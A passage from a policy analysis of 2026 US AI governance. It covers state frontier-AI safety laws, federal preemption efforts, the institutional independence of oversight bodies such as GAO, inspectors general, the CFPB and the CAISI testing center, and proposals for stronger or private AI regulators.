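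The threat to funding did not stop New York from finalizing its law in March 2026 or Illinois from passing one in July. It is unclear how much money either state could lose. Colorado did repeal its law against "algorithmic discrimination," but the governor who signed it in 2024 had doubts from the start, so federal pressure may not have been decisive. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that a federal proposal in July 2026 still singled out the repealed law.

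Two congressional drafts from 2026 would offer federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on June 4. It would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording probably covers much of the three state laws, though a state could argue that a duty to report incidents concerns a model's use more than its development.

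The draft would also require audits of leading laboratories twice a year, more often than Illinois will. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

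A Senate draft reported in September goes further on safety. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of the three states has the power to block unsafe models. But a president who wanted a model released could choose not to use that power, and the state reporting rules that could reveal the problem might no longer be in force.

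Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. Any bill Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities.

### Why an executive order is not enough

The Constitution ranks only itself, federal laws made under it, and treaties above state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can use one to tell the Justice Department to sue California, but not to release a company from its duties under SB 53.

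The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). To comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice, President George W. Bush had directed state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and the Court ruled 6–3 that the president's memorandum could not override the state's limits on repeated appeals.

A federal agency's regulation can preempt state law only if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject. The December 2025 order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules. The commission's authority comes from laws on communications by wire and radio, so a court might well doubt that that authority extends to how a company tests a model.

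The president also has limited power to attach conditions to federal money. Congress controls spending, and a state can challenge any condition that Congress did not authorize. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court required conditions on grants to be clear and related to the purpose of the money. A chatbot rule attached to a grant for rural internet cables might fail that test.

The litigation task force can still argue that a state law violates the Constitution by burdening trade between states. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A company might do better with a free speech claim against a law that forces it to publish its views on risk. But judges decide these claims one law at a time, and each law usually stays in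 force until a judge blocks it.

### What states do badly

Companies complain most about having to follow different rules in different states. Levi and colleagues call the result an "emerging patchwork," and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's law as "another unique state standard." The differences are small so far. New York and California require identical frameworks and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company can meet both states' incident deadlines by reporting to both within 72 hours.

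Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers will offer their models everywhere. That answers the practical complaint, but the standard is open to a democratic objection because voters in Texas and Ohio had no say in it. The problem would also get worse if 20 more states passed laws that did not copy California's. Twenty-six state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress in September 2026 to pass a comprehensive framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

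States also lack expertise. California and Illinois send incident reports to agencies that mostly handle disasters such as fires and floods, and New York chose its financial regulator. None of these agencies has a record of testing frontier models. New York and Illinois can charge developers for the cost of administering the law, which could pay for specialists without relying on a federal budget. Illinois also relies on outside auditors. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the California approach as a way to gather evidence before regulating further. That takes less technical skill than licensing models would, but someone still has to recognize when a company's report omits important information.

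States cannot regulate the federal government's own AI, and this is the hardest limit to overcome. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), when the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing the national bank, states have had no power to control federal operations. All three laws also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk. If the military lawfully used a model in an attack that killed 60 people, the deaths would not count as a catastrophic risk under these laws.

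SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. An agency could try to exploit this by putting a secrecy clause in its agreement with a developer. New York's law has no such exception, though a court might reach the same result under the Constitution.

States have some indirect influence over federal agencies. They can sue when an agency's decision harms them, as Colorado has often done. Under *Printz*, they can also refuse to have their police help with a federal program, and they can sometimes withhold state records that the program's software needs. An agency that can buy similar data from a private broker may not need the state's help.

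An industry that has the president's support may also be able to win over state politicians. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and arranged for changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm's earlier account, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described a yearly independent audit that is not in the final text.

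Hochul's changes may have been sensible, since they brought the law into line with California's. But AI investors have spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, announced in November 2025 that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor.

The number of states offers some protection against this. A company that weakens a bill in New York still has to deal with California and Illinois, and a single large state can force it to disclose information that people everywhere can use. After Anthropic and others raised concerns, Illinois lawmakers softened their bill by delaying the audit by a year and adding protections for company secrets. They still made the audit mandatory, about three months after New York finalized a law without one.

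## Which design features held, and a test for new proposals

State AI laws outlasted Trump's executive order because no president can dismiss the officials who enforce them. Most federal bodies have at least one weak point that a president can exploit. The table compares the bodies from the earlier cases and adds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders and is funded by the Federal Reserve instead of annual spending bills.

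| Body | Who appoints and removes | Money | Access to data | Must publish? | Can halt? | Route to court | Move that defeated it | Move that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI testing center | Commerce secretary, at will | Annual appropriation | What developers offer | No | No | None | Order to stop public reports | None so far |
| Inspectors general | President or agency head, after notice | Annual appropriation | Legal right, no quick enforcement | Final audits | No | None against the agency | Dismissal without notice; refused records | Firing the Pentagon's IG did not stop the Signal report |
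| FTC | President and Senate; at-will removal since 2026 | Annual appropriation | Company records | Some decisions | Companies only | Sues companies | Dismissal | Dismissal, until 2025 |
| Privacy board | President and Senate; no removal clause | Annual appropriation | Secret programs | Where secrecy rules allow | No | None | Dismissals that ended its quorum | None for long |
| GAO | President nominates; Congress removes | Annual appropriation | Legal right | Yes | No | May sue for records and withheld money | Ignored findings | Attacks on its opinions did not stop them |
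| Federal courts | President and Senate; life tenure | Congress; judges' pay protected | What the parties bring | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | Delay; dropping one plaintiff's case | Government-wide ban on Anthropic |
| State AI laws | State voters | State taxes and company fees | Company reports | Safety frameworks, not incident reports | No | Attorney general | None so far | Executive order; threat to grants |
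| Australian ombudsman | National government appoints | National budget | Legal right | No | No | None used | Misleading documents | None |
| Michigan auditor general | Legislature | State budget | Agency records | Yes | No | None used | None | None tried |
| CFPB | President, at will | Federal Reserve | Lenders' records | Some reports | Lenders only | Sues lenders; others sued to save it | Stop-work order, until a judge intervened | Refusal to request money |

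### Four patterns and their exceptions

Bodies that only report have mostly outlasted bodies that give orders. GAO, Michigan's auditor and several inspectors general kept publishing findings that embarrassed the executive, whereas the FTC lost its protection because it could command companies. But reporting bodies survive partly because they are weak, since a president has less reason to attack an office whose findings an agency can ignore. The testing center is an exception, because it could give no orders and still lost its public reports, which it needed permission to publish. Federal judges are also an exception, because they give orders and life tenure has kept them in place.

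Duties with deadlines have lasted better than practices left to officials' discretion. The Veterans Affairs inspector general still had to post final audits on time, but could end the urgent alerts because no law required them. Deadlines still need enforcement, as the Small Business Administration's late AI inventory shows.

A rule without a remedy fails once someone has a strong reason to break it, as happened with the notice rule for inspectors general and the commission that recommends candidates to lead GAO. Officials may still follow such a rule when doing so is little burden, as presidents did with the notice rule before 2025. A court can also enforce the rule if a plaintiff has another reason to sue, as Judge Lin did in Anthropic's case with a neglected duty to report to Congress.

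Several checks that look separate depend on the White House budget office, OMB. It writes the rules for agencies' AI and releases the money for the testing center and the inspectors general. One of its officials chairs the council of inspectors general, and another is the nominee to lead GAO. Its director, Russell Vought, has been running the CFPB. An administration that controls OMB can therefore weaken all of these checks within weeks. OMB does not control the states, and GAO and the courts apportion their own money once Congress has appropriated it.

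### What party control explains

Party control explains much of Congress's silence and many of the Senate's confirmations, but it does less to explain why the executive acted. Democrats had unified government in 2021–22, and Biden dismissed no inspectors general in those years. He did fire the head of the Social Security Administration in July 2021, despite a statute protecting that official, because his lawyers read recent Supreme Court rulings as allowing it. Presidents of both parties have used the removal power, but only one recent president has used it to dismiss most of the cabinet departments' inspectors general at once.

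One administration is responsible for most of the American cases since 2025, so we can't tell from them how another president would have behaved with the same Congress. The next two years offer a partial test, because the president stays while the majority in Congress changes. If party control was the main cause, the administration should start producing documents and publishing test results once its opponents can issue subpoenas. If the administration's conduct was the main cause, only the moves that need Senate votes should become harder. Even then, a later president of either party can copy the tactics that worked.

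### Money outside annual appropriations

In 2010, Congress tried to protect the CFPB's funding from yearly budget fights. The director asks the Federal Reserve for the amount "reasonably necessary" to do the bureau's work, up to a cap, and the Fed pays it from its "combined earnings." The law also exempts the money from apportionment, so OMB cannot hold it back. In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement 7–2, holding that a law satisfies the Constitution's Appropriations Clause when it identifies the money's source and purpose.

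The weak point was that the CFPB's director has to request the bureau's funding from the Fed. Presidents have been able to fire the director at will since 2020, and Vought became acting director in February 2025. That month he told staff to stop work and told the Fed that he needed no money for the next quarter. Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued an injunction in March to keep the bureau running.

In November 2025 the Justice Department's legal office, answering a request from Vought, concluded that the Fed's "combined earnings," which fund the bureau, meant its profits rather than its revenue. The Fed's interest costs had exceeded its income since 2022, so under this reading the bureau had nothing to draw on. Vought told Congress that the bureau would run short.

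Jackson rejected this reading on December 30 in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), calling the shortfall "the intended result of the defendants' own actions." Her injunction had forbidden a work stoppage by "any other means," and she held that refusing to ask for money would count as such a means. Vought requested $145 million on January 9 and did not appeal, according to *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

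In March 2026, a California judge went further, finding a duty to work out what the bureau needs and to request it, and permanently barred the CFPB from relying on the opposite theory (Goodwin, 2026, *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory*). A third judge ruled against the administration in September (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). The states' lawsuit in Oregon was still under way in October (Farrell and Mustafa, 2026, *State of New York v. Vought*).

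Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) defends the administration's view, arguing that reading "earnings" as revenue creates a serious problem under the Appropriations Clause. The 2024 ruling weakens that argument, but the justices did not decide what "combined earnings" means.

The CFPB's funding held because a union, consumer groups and states could sue to enforce a duty in the statute. That did not protect the bureau from Congress. In July 2025 the Republican majorities cut the funding cap from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses (adjusted for inflation), using a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Secure funding also doesn't guarantee that the bureau can keep its staff. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit in June 2026 blocked an attempt to fire nearly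 two-thirds of the workforce. But Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* reports that a plan to lay off about half of the remaining employees went to a district judge for review, so large cuts may still come.

### The CAISI bill against nine executive moves

On June 25, 2026, the House science committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill to write the testing center, then called CAISI, into law. It would authorize $20 million a year, twice the maximum that Congress appropriated for 2026, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The bill would also let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service pay rules, and any number of other staff at ordinary government salaries.

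Roll Call reported that the sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" for so many duties. He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift the cap on experts, then withdrew both because he thought nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also favored more money but did not want a fight over it to endanger the bill.

The table tests the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) against the nine ways to disable a check.

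| Executive move | What the bill provides | Would the move still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the head | The secretary appoints a director, with no fixed term or limit on removal | Yes |
| Leave the post vacant | An appointment within three months of enactment; no rule for later vacancies | Yes, after the first director leaves |
| Appoint an ally | Relevant experience, which the department judges | Yes |
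| Withhold money | An authorization, with no protection from OMB | Yes |
| Refuse data | Voluntary agreements with developers | Yes |
| Stop publication | The director "may" publish an evaluation | Yes |
| Reorganize the office | A legal home in NIST | Harder formally; aides could still direct it informally |
| Override state law | No preemption, but states may not use what a company gives the center to regulate it | Yes, by other means |
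| Ignore the finding | No enforcement power and no duty to respond | Yes |

The bill would still improve on the present arrangement. A president could not abolish the center by order, and its director could send assessments to the National Security Council without going through the commerce secretary. The secretary would also have to report to Congress each year on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps, though not on its test results. But the whole section would expire after five years, so a majority that disliked the center could end it by not renewing the section.

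### A stronger draft and what it would cost

Five changes would close most of these gaps.

| Change | What the law would require | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory duties | An evaluation of each covered model that reaches the public | Less freedom to concentrate on the riskiest models |
| Automatic publication | A summary online 60 days after the model's release, without anyone's approval | Rushed security reviews; developers may share less |
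| Succession rule | The senior career deputy takes over at once | Possible constitutional challenge; the deputy may be a poor choice |
| Protected funding | Developers' fees go into a fund that OMB does not apportion | Less control for Congress; higher costs for companies |
| Right to sue | People who rely on the reports can ask a judge to order publication | Lawsuits, and doubts about standing |

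A mandatory duty to evaluate models would fail without enough staff. If an evaluation takes four experts one month, fifteen experts can form three full teams and finish 36 evaluations a year. If developers release 60 covered models in a year, the center would miss its legal deadline for 24 of them. Congress would have to lift the cap on experts or limit the duty to the most capable models.

Officials should not be able to expand the limits on publication at will. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose three tiers of disclosure for an AI evaluator: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. The center could publish the rating on the fixed date even if officials were still arguing over the rest. The bill's present confidentiality clause would hinder this, because it requires a company's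 consent before the center can publish information the company provided. A compromise could protect trade secrets but not test results. Some developers might then refuse to share models early, so the center would also have to test public versions without their help.

The succession rule is modest enough that it might survive in court. The commerce secretary, not the president, appoints the director, and older Supreme Court decisions let Congress protect some officers of that rank. The draft could go further by voiding a dismissal unless the secretary first sends Congress reasons and waits 30 days, giving the director a remedy that the inspectors general lacked. Courts might strike down this clause after *Slaughter*, so the law should state that the other clauses remain in force without it.

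The CFPB's experience suggests that funding should be paid automatically rather than only when a director requests it. Equal fees totaling $100 million a year would cost each of the five developers with testing agreements $20 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is 4%, so the fee should rise with revenue. A later Congress could still cut the fee.

The right to sue should cover only publication. Judges would then stay out of technical disputes, and competitors could not use a lawsuit to hold up a rival's product. The most likely plaintiffs are state attorneys general and groups that advise buyers.

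Even with these changes, the president could ignore a bad result and could probably replace the director after a month. The changes might also lose the bill votes. The committee unanimously backed a bill that gave the center no power over anyone, and Trump could veto a stronger one.

### A private standards body for AI

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a different plan in July 2026, titled *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He argues that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it and that testing has to adapt quickly. He proposes a standards body modeled on FINRA, with independent experts and open-source developers on its board. Industry would provide most of the funding, because good testers and large-scale computing are expensive.

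The body would use regularly updated benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier," rather than the fixed computing threshold in the state laws. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could offer it in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

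Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, recounts that David Sacks, who had opposed a 90-day government review, thought such a body was better than direct regulation. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the Treasury secretary had helped develop a similar plan under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

A president could not fire this body's staff or withhold its fees, but could probably fire the SEC commissioners who supervised it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit found that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body trying to keep a model off the market would likely need similar government review, so an administration that favored the release could overrule it.

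The companies paying for the body might also weaken it. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. Kahn reports that a consulting firm found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. A former FINRA enforcement chief has said that some large brokerages find occasional fines cheaper than compliance. Nguyen and her coauthors compare the plan with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid the agencies that rated them.

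Nguyen and colleagues propose that industry pay for shared testing equipment, neutral funders pay for writing the standards, and separate public-interest institutions run the evaluations. They would also tie several years of funding to guaranteed access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. These changes would make the body much more independent, though it would need to find neutral funders. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants a clear timetable for making the tests mandatory. Without one, a company could leave when it expected a bad result.

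### Repairing inspectors general and expanding GAO

In *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General*, Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026) propose giving inspectors general (IGs) fixed terms that do not overlap with those of the officials who appoint them, allowing their removal only for cause, and banning punitive budget cuts. They would also have the Senate confirm each IG's deputy, who would take over if the post fell vacant. They argue that IGs will use their powers fully only if they do not fear retaliation. Lang is New York State's inspector general, so she knows the job firsthand but also has an interest in protecting it.

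These proposals were published in May 2026, a month before *Slaughter*, a ruling that makes for-cause protection much riskier for an official inside the executive branch. The confirmed deputy is the more promising idea. A president could fire the deputy too, but would then need another successor. The budget rule would help less than it seems to, because IG offices lost staff even while Congress kept their average funding steady. A minimum staffing level would address that directly, but might mean paying for positions an office doesn't need.

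Eichenthal and colleagues also want IGs to judge their work more by whether government improves and less by arrests and money recovered. That would matter for AI, because an audit showing that software wrongly denies benefits may cost the government money rather than recover it. Lerner (2026), in *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs*, expects the debate over how to fix the system to reach a critical point soon.

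Congress could put an AI audit unit in GAO more easily, since GAO already has technology specialists and a method for auditing AI. A statute could require the unit to audit a set number of high-impact systems each year and publish its findings by a fixed date. If the unit had 40 people at $250,000 each, it would need $10 million, about 1.2% of GAO's budget. Like the rest of GAO, the unit could only report, and it could not test models from companies that have no dealings with the government.

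The draft Great American AI Act would give GAO a different AI assignment: evaluating agencies' progress in adopting AI and identifying laws that burden it, according to FedScoop. An agency could show good progress in adopting AI while using software that makes bad decisions. The draft would also have the testing center license private auditors to check developers' compliance and report to the center, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If the center had no duty to publish those audits, an administration could keep them private too.

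Philip Joyce, a public policy professor, argues in Debt Dispatch that Congress should stop letting the president choose GAO's head and should let its members sue when GAO finds that the executive has illegally withheld money. Such suits could keep an AI program's funding from depending on one cautious official, but the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual legislators usually lack standing to defend Congress's powers. The Foundation for American Innovation would instead end GAO's role in enforcing the impoundment law, to keep the agency out of political conflict. Joyce thinks some conflict is unavoidable if GAO does its job. He notes that GAO testified to Congress only 46 times in fiscal 2025, against a target of 90, and suspects that the majority did not want to publicize criticism of the administration. A new AI unit could also get few hearings, even if its audits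 were excellent.

### When the watchdog is wrong

A body that elected leaders cannot steer may end up serving the industry it tests. It may also be too cautious. If a medical AI system would prevent 200 deaths a year and turns out to be safe, a 90-day review leads to about 50 deaths that earlier release would have prevented. The review may still be justified if dangerous systems are common enough, but officials who get blamed for accidents and not for delays will tend to wait too long.

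Both risks are smaller if the protected office only tests and publishes its results. An overcautious office could then embarrass the president but not block a useful product. If the office also published its methods, universities and rival evaluators could repeat its tests and expose a result that favored a company. Capture would still do harm, because a favorable report can protect a bad program, as the Australian ombudsman's report did for Robodebt.

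Congress also needs a way to correct the office. The CAISI bill's five-year expiry forces a review, but it lets opponents close the office by stalling. A law could require a public evaluation in the fifth year and keep the office open unless Congress voted to close it.

Publishing may not be enough for a model that could cause a catastrophe soon after release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model from its first day. That would help if the president took the danger seriously, but after *Slaughter* the president could fire the agency's head for refusing to approve a release. Congress could require the agency to publish test results before approving a model, so that a president who overruled the testers would have to do so publicly, before anyone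 could use the model.
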